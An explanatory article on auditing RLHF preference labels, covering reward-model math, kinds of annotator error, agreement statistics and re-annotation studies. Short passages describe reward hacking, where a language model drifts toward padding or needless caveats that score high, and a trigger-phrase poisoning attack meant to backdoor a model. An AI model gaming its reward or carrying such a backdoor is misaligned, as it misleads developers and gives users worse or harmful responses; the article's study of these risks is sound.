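# Auditing human preference labels for reward models: annotator reliability models and gradient-based attribution

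## What is a preference label, and how can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments to train language models toward goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Developers show a person a prompt and two responses, ask which response is better, and record the answer as a preference label. They use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model learns about quality from the labels alone, so an error in the labels can become an error in the language model's behavior.

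Auditing the labels means searching them for such errors, mainly with two families of methods. Latent-class models treat the correct label as unobserved and estimate how often each annotator errs, mainly from how annotators agree and disagree. Gradient-based attribution starts with a mistake the reward model makes and traces it back to the comparisons that contributed most to it.

### From the screen to the score

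*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), includes a comparison from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged responses from 21 language models. The user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's response. Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018, so this label is right.

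Annotators usually enter more detail than training uses. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes five-point scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie, used in early work at the AI company Anthropic. PRISM's users scored each response from 1 to 100, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). Developers commonly reduce all this to one bit: chosen or rejected. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this bit gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. The bit is also purely relative, since "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong.

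To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number, r. They connect these numbers to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

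P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The margin of a comparison is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 when the margin is 2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.12 when it is −2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every margin unchanged, so a single score means nothing by itself.

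Training then minimizes the average of a loss, −log σ(margin), over all comparisons. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at 0 and 2.13 at −2. Suppose the reward model already scores the Ramaphosa response 2 points above the Zuma response, and an annotator clicks on Zuma by mistake. The margin for that comparison is −2. Parameter updates depend on the slope of the loss, which has size 0.88 at this margin but would have been 0.12 if the annotator had clicked correctly, so the wrong label has about seven times as much effect on the update as the right one would have had. In general, once a reward model scores one response above another, a label that contradicts that ranking affects training more than a label that confirms it.

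### What the score is for

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Without a constraint, the language model can drift into text very different from anything the annotators compared, where the scores are least trustworthy. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over responses have moved from those of a reference model, typically the same model before this stage. The algorithm then maximizes the average reward minus τ times the divergence, so a larger τ keeps the model closer to the reference model.

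Best-of-N uses the reward model without further training. It samples N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. When N is 1, the reward model has no effect. As N grows, the selection favors high scores more strongly.

Both procedures can produce reward hacking, which Liu and colleagues define as optimization toward responses that score high without being correspondingly good. Common symptoms are repetition, padding and exaggerated style. Reward hacking happens because any learned score is true quality plus some error, so selecting the highest-scoring responses partly selects for error. High accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not rule this out, because optimization favors unusual responses.

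Even the correct PRISM label carries some of this risk. GPT-4's response was accurate, but also long and full of caveats. A reward model that learned only "caveats are good" would predict this label correctly, and a language model optimized against it might add warnings to every response.

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. DPO makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and faulty labels affect the language model without passing through a reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace preferences with an automatic check of the answer. Human labels are therefore needed mainly where nobody can look up the answer, such as for tone, safety or the quality of advice. The South African question is unusual because its answer can be looked up, which makes it a convenient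 example for what follows.

### Seven different things that look like a bad label

Suppose the dataset contains the comparison with the label reversed, so that it records the annotator as choosing Zuma. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists many ways human feedback goes wrong, and several of them would produce this record.

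The most innocent error is a slip. The annotator read both responses, knew that Ramaphosa was the right answer, and hit the wrong button or misread which end of the scale meant A. If slips are unrelated to the content of the responses, they flip labels at random, which is fairly benign. Suppose that people would choose the better response 88 percent of the time without slips, and that slips reverse one label in ten at random. The observed rate falls to 80 percent, and the reward margin that fits it falls from 2 to about 1.4. The reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but by a smaller margin.

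Tired or hurried annotators rarely choose at random. Many annotators earn a fixed amount per comparison, and Casper and colleagues observe that this rewards cutting corners. Some annotators hand the work to a chatbot. Others might always click the left-hand response, or the one that looks more thorough at a glance. Choosing the more thorough-looking response gives the right label on the South African comparison, since the longer response is the true one. Careless work and wrong labels overlap only in part, so an audit that finds one has not necessarily found the other.

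An annotator may also not know the right answer. Someone who last followed South African politics in 2015 will choose Zuma after careful reading, and will choose Zuma again next week. An expert would easily avoid this mistake, but many real tasks are harder than naming a president. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people evaluating machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Fluent wording makes the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotators' preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common source of error in preference data.

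Now change the responses so that the correct one is the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the false one is a long, courteous paragraph about President Zuma. An annotator who leans toward length will tend to choose the paragraph, and so will everyone else with the same leaning. This is a shared bias. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, study two of the best known: length bias, a preference for longer responses whatever their quality, and sycophancy bias, a preference for responses that agree with the user or flatter them. (For a sycophantic version, let the user write "I'm fairly sure it's still Zuma" and let one response agree.)

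Collecting more labels averages out random slips but not a bias that annotators share. Suppose that on content alone annotators would favor the true answer by a margin of 1, but length adds 2 points to the false one. The probability of a correct label is then σ(−1), or about 0.27, and ten times as many labels would only estimate that probability more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about working conditions. If strain or distress shifts what annotators reward in one direction, averaging over more labels will not remove the effect. They present this shift as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that there is little public evidence about strain in preference work specifically. The statistical argument holds for a persistent shift from any cause.

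Deliberate corruption can be disguised as any of the problems above. A saboteur who always chooses the false response soon stands out, but a more careful one labels honestly unless the prompt contains a trigger phrase, and then always prefers the harmful response, hoping the finished model will misbehave whenever the phrase appears. Casper and colleagues described this attack in 2023 and said it was unclear whether it was feasible in RLHF.

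The remaining two cases are not annotator errors. Suppose both responses are correct, but one gives only the name and the other adds GPT-4's advice to check a current source. A person who wants a quick fact prefers the first, and a person who values caution prefers the second. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with higher stakes, in which a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one, so somebody could reasonably call either label wrong. Sometimes such a difference comes from the instructions rather than from values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, a problem that a clearer question would fix.

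Finally, suppose the two responses are "Cyril Ramaphosa." and "It's Cyril Ramaphosa." Hardly anyone prefers one to the other, but if the interface has no tie button, the annotator has to choose. Survey researchers call an answer with no preference behind it a non-attitude. Lambert shows a real example in which ChatGPT gave an ordinary user two responses with almost the same content to compare. The standard loss gives a label from such a choice the same form and weight as one that reflects a strong preference.

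### What the datasets record

All seven cases appear in the data as a prompt, two responses and a label. To tell them apart, an auditor also needs to know who chose, how long they took, what others chose on the same comparison, or what the same person chose when asked again. Public datasets differ a good deal in how much of this information they keep. Zhang and colleagues compare three datasets, including their own Community Alignment and Anthropic's HH, an early and still widely used set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

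| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Labels linked to individual annotators? | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts, fewer elsewhere |

*Hybrid preferences*, a paper from the research institute Ai2, describes MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons. MultiPref also has overlapping annotations, four for each comparison, which Kaufmann and colleagues could group by annotator.

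Knowing who gave each label helps little if each person gave only a few. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. If an annotator's true error rate were 10 percent, an estimate from 19 labels would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even with a perfect answer key. With 67 labels, it would be about 4 points. Without an answer key, the estimate is less precise.

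Timing data are less complete. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk find that datasets open to outside analysis often include timestamps, less reliably include annotator identities, and usually lack time on task, breaks and workload. Time on task would be useful because people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that people differ in their baseline speed, though, so response times are most useful when compared within a single annotator's work.

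Repeated items are rarer still. Ghafouri and colleagues note that detecting non-attitudes by consistency over time requires showing the same item in more than one session, and few collectors pay an annotator to label the same item twice. Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models on their own prompts, keeps ties and "both are bad" as outcomes. But prompts almost never recur across pairs of models in the release of 128,287 comparisons catalogued in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*.

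The written documentation often does not fill the gap. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) audited 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, covering all kinds of human annotation, and found that they frequently left out annotators' training, demographics and measured agreement. AI companies may well have more detailed records, but outsiders cannot check. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

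These gaps limit which audits are possible. To estimate each annotator's error rate, a latent-class model needs a record of which labels came from the same person, and usually needs labels from several people on the same comparisons. HH does not include either kind of data. Gradient-based attribution doesn't require them because it uses the trained reward model and its training comparisons, but it does need a validation set, which is a small set of comparisons with labels that there is good reason to trust.

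## When annotators disagree, is one of them mistaken?

Anthropic's HH dataset has only one label per comparison, but the company's researchers compared their own choices with those of their crowdworkers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed about 63 percent of the time and describes this as poor. Two people choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time. The 37 percent disagreement doesn't establish how many labels are wrong, because very different amounts of error can produce the same agreement rate.

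### What an agreement rate can tell

Suppose that every comparison has a correct label, and that a researcher and a crowdworker each choose it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 63 percent of comparisons, p is about 0.755, so each is wrong about a quarter of the time. If instead the researcher is always right, the same agreement rate means the crowdworker is wrong 37 percent of the time. This rate could also arise without any errors. If people always agree on 26 percent of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest because they have no preference, they will agree on 0.26 + 0.74/2 = 0.63 of them.

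The formula also gives 0.63 when p is 0.245, which means both annotators are usually wrong. Shared bias makes accuracy even harder to infer from agreement, because it raises agreement. For example, two annotators who always choose the longer response agree on every comparison.

Researchers don't provide a fixed standard either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects figures from early work on language models. In one project, researchers choosing among four responses agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time and with their paid annotators 38 or 46 percent of the time, depending on the task (chance would give 25 percent). In a later project that trained its annotators closely, researchers agreed with annotators 77 percent of the time but with each other only 73 percent of the time. If one researcher's choices had served as the answer key, about a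 quarter of a colleague's choices would have counted as errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that two of its authors separately judged 200 pairs of responses to HH prompts and agreed on 78 percent. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.527.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement about overall preference presumably came from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently, which is not a mistake.

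### Where the 20 to 40 percent estimate comes from

An often repeated estimate is that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are noisy. It comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. The paper supports the estimate with a table of rates from earlier papers, in which only one row concerns human annotators. That row gives 19 to 37 percent, which the paper attributes to crowdworkers studied in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

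Zheng and colleagues had no ground truth. Their 58 annotators were mostly graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts. Two annotators picked the same winner 81 percent of the time when neither declared a tie, and gave the same verdict 63 percent of the time with ties included. They therefore disagreed 19 percent and 37 percent of the time, respectively.

So the human figure is a disagreement rate, and it would overstate error even if every disagreement involved a mistake, because only one of two people who choose opposite responses has to be wrong. Under the simple model above, 19 percent disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 11 percent for each person. The 37 percent also includes cases where one person saw a narrow winner and the other saw a tie, and those judgments hardly contradict each other.

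The remaining rows record how often AI judges or reward models chose differently from people, with rates between 15 and about 41 percent. When a reward model fails to predict a human label, the fault may lie with the model, the label or neither. The estimate is therefore best read as the rate at which two judges differ, often including a machine. Gao and colleagues don't rely on this estimate in their experiments, because they treat a large reward model's preferences as correct by definition and then corrupt a known share of them.

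### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements one by one. With help from the datasets' creators, they released the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had been available only with combined labels. MultiPref has four annotations per comparison. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

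A comparison counts as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverge. The standard release of HelpSteer2 contains fewer of these cases because it excludes comparisons with high disagreement.

The team read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three team members then assigned these causes to 50 new comparisons from each dataset.

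| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
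| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160 percent because one disagreement can have several causes. In a typical verbosity case, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model gives 356 words of considerations while the other gives 53 words. In one underspecified prompt, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other is only a command prompt. The paper concludes that individual taste and differing interpretations influence more than 75 percent of the disagreements.

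That conclusion is plausible, but the study provides less evidence about annotator error than it seems to. The "errors" in the last row are faults in the responses, such as an invented algorithm, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. None of the ten categories covers annotators who misclicked or did not read the text. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25 percent of the disagreements, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not measure that. They inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a careless click could easily be classified as "verbosity". The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets.

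The study's evidence about reward models is firmer. The team trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, once with the majority label for each comparison and once with every annotator's label as a separate training example, and measured the probability each model gave to the response it favored. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was no less confident where annotators were split, and if anything slightly more confident. It averaged 0.786 on comparisons where no annotator opposed the majority, 0.798 on diverging comparisons, and 0.820 on those where annotators had significant preferences in both directions. Training on all labels lowered confidence everywhere, but the averages were still nearly equal, at 0.669 where annotators agreed and 0.663 where they diverged.

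Majority voting explains part of this, since it gives a four-to-none vote and a three-to-one vote the same label. Keeping each annotator's label separate preserves the split. For a three-to-one vote, the loss is then lowest when the reward model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.1. But the models evidently did not learn to predict such splits on new comparisons. Even a perfect fit would be ambiguous, because a margin of zero can mean either that nobody can tell the two responses apart or that people are evenly divided and hold strong preferences.

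Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether small margins between reward scores identify the comparisons on which annotators diverged. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diverging comparison ranks above a randomly chosen one with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then trained reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response, fitted to the whole spread of annotators' judgments. These models reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and picked the preferred response about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work on four datasets, using the share of annotators on each side in place of a majority label. A learned variance can indicate that people will probably disagree about a response, but not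 whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because half of them missed a false claim.

Forced choices are part of the trouble, because they make people reject responses they may find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. They used 107 prompts about local life in Malaysia, each with three responses, and asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each response they saw was acceptable, and why. For instance, a person might accept either 1957 or 1963 as the year Malaysia became independent, since the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Three participants judged the responses to each prompt. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three responses were each acceptable to a majority of those participants.

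The 79 percent is weaker evidence of several shared points of view than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The written reasons, some of which appeal to coherent local or practical considerations, are better evidence that the acceptances were meaningful. Still, the study shows that "rejected" means little when most of the responses on offer are good enough.

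### Can a reward model serve as the judge?

HH has no divided votes to study, so *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares its human labels with the preferences of eight reward models that scored high on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The paper calls these "gold" reward models and counts how many agree with each label. All eight agreed with 37.07 percent of the labels, four to seven with 37.16 percent, one to three with 18.66 percent, and none with 7.11 percent. The last two groups, which are the paper's "over 25%" of the data with low or no agreement, make up 39 percent of the harmlessness comparisons but only 21 percent of the helpfulness comparisons.

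Some of the unanimous rejections are easy to understand. In one, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labeled as better suggested talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs, while the other recommended a dog bed and toys.

To explain these numbers, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 comparisons from each of the four groups and gave them to three new annotators, who could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad" and had to explain every choice. The researchers sorted the problems into six sources. Clear mislabeling accounted for 64 percent of the cases in which the new annotators and all eight models opposed the original label. Where the annotators called both responses bad, the main sources were harmful suggestions in both (39 percent) and false or irrelevant content in both (36 percent). Disagreements among the new annotators came mostly from different thresholds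 for the same criterion (37 percent), different criteria (29 percent), and questions whose answer depends on the user's taste (28 percent), while mislabeling accounted for 2 percent.

These results do not support reading "over 25%" as an error rate. Even if the 64 percent applied to the entire no-agreement group, that group would contribute mislabeled comparisons amounting to 4.6 percent of HH. There may be more in the other groups, but a sample of 160 comparisons cannot pin down how many. (Min and colleagues re-annotated 100 comparisons for a similar check on their own method, which comes up later.)

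The committee is more trustworthy if its members make independent mistakes. Suppose a human label is correct and each of eight reward models would agree with it with probability 0.8. If their errors are independent, all eight will disagree with the label about three times in a million, so unanimous disagreement would be almost conclusive evidence that the label is wrong. But if training on similar data has biased all eight toward long, confident responses, they will make the same mistakes, and their agreement may be little more informative than a single model's judgment. The new annotators mostly agreed with the committee when it was unanimous, which is evidence that it is reliable. On the harmlessness comparisons, reward models are also limited because they cannot label both responses bad. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their gold models may not match true human preferences.

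Language models used as judges raise the same question. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 model matched the average human rating better than individual workers matched the average of the others. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.583 for o3 and 0.320 for the workers. A model may well predict a crowd's average better than most of its members can. That is useful for finding slips, but it does not help when the average reflects a shared bias or when a minority has good reasons to differ.

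Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw this second problem in practice. On MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the comparisons where annotators diverged, about as often as when they agreed (73.1 percent). They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model. Whenever one response complied with a request and another refused, the judge chose the one that complied.

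A committee of reward models seems more useful for choosing which labels people should check. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to look again when every model's ranking contradicts their label, and assigning extra annotators to comparisons where the models' rankings differ. In a separate experiment on data cleaning, they also tried flipping and removing labels automatically.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

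During data collection, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own and asked whether it was reasonable. People found it reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 percent. So in roughly 40 percent, they found GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their own, which suggests that both labels were defensible. Willingness to change suggests that the first label was a mistake, although some people may simply have deferred to the model.

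*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) bases its procedure on this distinction. The task was natural language inference rather than preference labeling. Annotators took one sentence as a premise and decided whether a second sentence was true, false or undetermined. In the first round, four annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels, with a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The paper counts a label as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own reason for it in the second round.

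For example, one premise stated that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and annotators judged whether this contradicted the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator said it did, because "5 or 6 cents" is not $5, but later rejected that reason. Two others chose "undetermined" because the premise gives only a lower limit, and everyone accepted that label. "Contradiction" therefore counted as an error, even though two of the first annotator's three colleagues still found the reason for it acceptable.

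Annotators accepted 88.57 percent of their own pairs, and a majority of their colleagues accepted 82.82 percent. Of the 500 items, 188 had at least one label that the annotators who gave it later rejected. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after removing labels that annotators rejected themselves, and to 0.69 after removing those that their colleagues rejected. The rise is partly automatic, since removing labels that a majority rejects is bound to increase agreement. The remaining variation is more telling, as items still had 1.5 accepted labels on average after self-checking.

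In the South African example, the procedure would catch slips well. An annotator who had clicked on Zuma by accident would struggle to explain the choice and would later withdraw it. An annotator who believed that Zuma was still president would defend the label both times, and only better-informed colleagues would reject it. If every annotator leaned toward long answers, perhaps nobody would object, and their explanations would probably praise the response's thoroughness rather than mention its length.

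The main obstacle is the time this takes. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all four annotators, for items much shorter than most chatbot responses. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators with language models, which write a reason for every label they can justify and then score each reason for validity. At first, the models justified too many labels, nearly all three on every item, while the human annotators had used 1.76 on average. Discarding low-scoring reasons brought the distribution of labels closer to that of 100 crowdworkers, and removing the errors the models detected improved later training more than removing those the human annotators had identified. But the models assessed reasons they had written themselves, so the procedure does not show whether the original annotator had a reason.

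In preference data, Yeh and colleagues' re-annotation comes closest to VariErr, but new people wrote the reasons, so nobody could withdraw their own label. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a rule that takes less work, based on quality grades for the two responses. The researchers remove a record if the chosen response has a lower grade than the rejected one, because the record contradicts itself. If two annotators both grade the chosen response higher but disagree about the rejected one's grade, they keep both records. The rule catches some errors without interviews, but it can't identify a mistake when two annotators make opposite choices and each one's grades match their choice.

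*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reanalyzed the VariErr data and found that the four annotators used the labels in different proportions, so they were not interchangeable. Such stable differences rule out pure chance, but they could still be errors rather than legitimate differences, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will misunderstand them on every item.

Annotators can also argue with each other directly. In *Cicero* (2018), crowdworkers discussed their answers over several turns, and individual accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent on a word-association game that had right answers. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) has people deliberate over cases where they really disagree, rather than cases that are merely ambiguous, and write a guideline for similar cases in future. A guideline will make later labels agree, but it can make them more correct only if those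 cases have right answers.

### Mistaken by whose standard?

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose that the answer depends on the task. They define noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label, and they place tasks on a scale borrowed from earlier work on content analysis. Manifest content, such as how often a name occurs in a document, is at one end. If annotators disagree about that number, somebody miscounted. Latent pattern content, such as what an image shows, is in the middle, where guidelines settle most cases but leave some ambiguous. Latent projective content, such as whether a remark is sexist, is at the other end, and people have to draw on their own experience and beliefs to judge it. Kraus and Kroll want disagreement to be preserved and analyzed as tasks move toward this end.

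They do not claim that all disagreement on subjective tasks is meaningful. They recommend clear guidelines, practice rounds, short sessions and small pilot studies, because people get tired and misread instructions on those tasks too. But they warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one case they recount, researchers classified television programs by violence, using such strict definitions that coders agreed very well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

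The scale is hard to apply to preference labels because a single comparison can involve all of it. The annotator gives one label that covers both which response names the right president, which is a matter of fact, and whether the advice to check a current source is helpful or tiresome, which is a matter of taste.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) classifies annotation by the purpose the annotator's judgment serves. In the extension model, annotators stand in for the developers and try to choose as the developers would. In the evidence model, they give independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority model, a representative group of annotators has some right to decide how the system should behave.

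Each model implies a different definition of error. Suppose the developers want caveats, but an annotator shown the two correct responses about Ramaphosa picks the bare one over the one with caveats. Under extension, the annotator has made a mistake, and the developers are free to overrule it. Under evidence, the choice is valid data about the community's preferences unless it misreports what the annotator prefers, though the dataset as a whole would be misleading if its annotators were unrepresentative. Under authority, the choice is a vote, and overruling it because the developers disagree would defeat the purpose of asking, although Coyne limits this discretion by requiring that an annotator's view of harmfulness be reasonable. An annotator who says that Zuma is president, however, gives incorrect evidence about a fact, whatever the developers believe.

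The choice of model also determines which checks make sense. Comparing labels with the developers' own answers suits extension. Measuring agreement between annotators suits both extension and evidence about facts, since in both cases all annotators are trying to reach the same answer. Coyne advises against both checks when annotators report a population's preferences or exercise authority, because there is no reason to expect them to agree in those cases.

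Published projects treat disagreement differently. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against annotators if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's team let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classifies as an evidence model. The 63 percent on HH would have counted against annotators under OpenAI's standard, but Anthropic's team accepted some disagreement by deliberately leaving the definitions open.

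Many projects never tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI's instructions called for responses that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, where annotators answer different questions, and suggests that it may partly explain the low agreement rates in the literature. If so, an auditor who compares annotators with each other will blame them for disagreement that the instructions caused. Coyne proposes splitting the judgment into separate dimensions and choosing a model for each, so that experts might judge accuracy and a representative group might judge tone. The higher agreement in *Safe RLHF* suggests that at least the splitting is practical.

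A label that the annotator would take back on a second look is unreliable, whether it is meant to convey the developers' wishes, a fact, or the annotator's own preference. Another annotator's disagreement is weak evidence of such a label. The most direct way to find one is to ask the same person to label the same example again.

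## Does an annotator give the same answer twice?

Two people may label a comparison differently because their tastes, knowledge or readings of the instructions differ. These normally stay the same when one person labels the same comparison twice, so a changed answer probably comes from a slip, a lapse of attention or the lack of a settled preference.

Having annotators label the same comparisons twice can therefore help show whether they disagree because they slip at random or because their tastes differ, which the agreement rate alone can't show. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63 percent of comparisons. If they all slipped at random on about a quarter of their choices, a crowdworker who labeled everything again would repeat only about 63 percent of the earlier answers. If they had firm but different tastes, the crowdworker would repeat nearly all of them. The formula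 for agreement between two annotators also applies to one annotator's two answers. An annotator who has a settled choice but departs from it at random 10 percent of the time would give the same answer twice 82 percent of the time, whether or not that choice is correct.

### Answers with no preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that they correlated weakly on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion, and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some RLHF labels are also such "non-attitudes", and that developers should find out whether a label reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with other labels.

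They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone with a constructed preference may care about the matter but has not settled how to weigh its parts. In classic experiments, people chose A over B but then rated B higher, or decided differently when a 90 percent survival rate was described as a 10 percent mortality rate.

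The distinction between a weak preference and a non-attitude matters for training. If someone would choose A three times out of four because A has more in its favor, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such labels can be defensible. A label that reflects a non-attitude carries no information about quality, but we can't tell from a single label which kind it is.

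### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used a model that measures text similarity to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person in two existing datasets. In PRISM, users set their scores from 1 to 100 with a slider, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

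Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because some of the paired items could reasonably get different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. A robustness check at the same similarity cutoff found 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9 percent of them inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference. PRISM shows up to four responses to each opening prompt, so a check that matched only the prompts would include many pairs with different responses.

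The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they expected annotators to find one prompt more harmful. For example, a question about household items misused for self-injury should score lower if the user wants to avoid the risks. The paper's appendix defines a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as a consistent answer. About 106 of the 673 observations had such a gap, yet the total of 240 inconsistent answers includes them.

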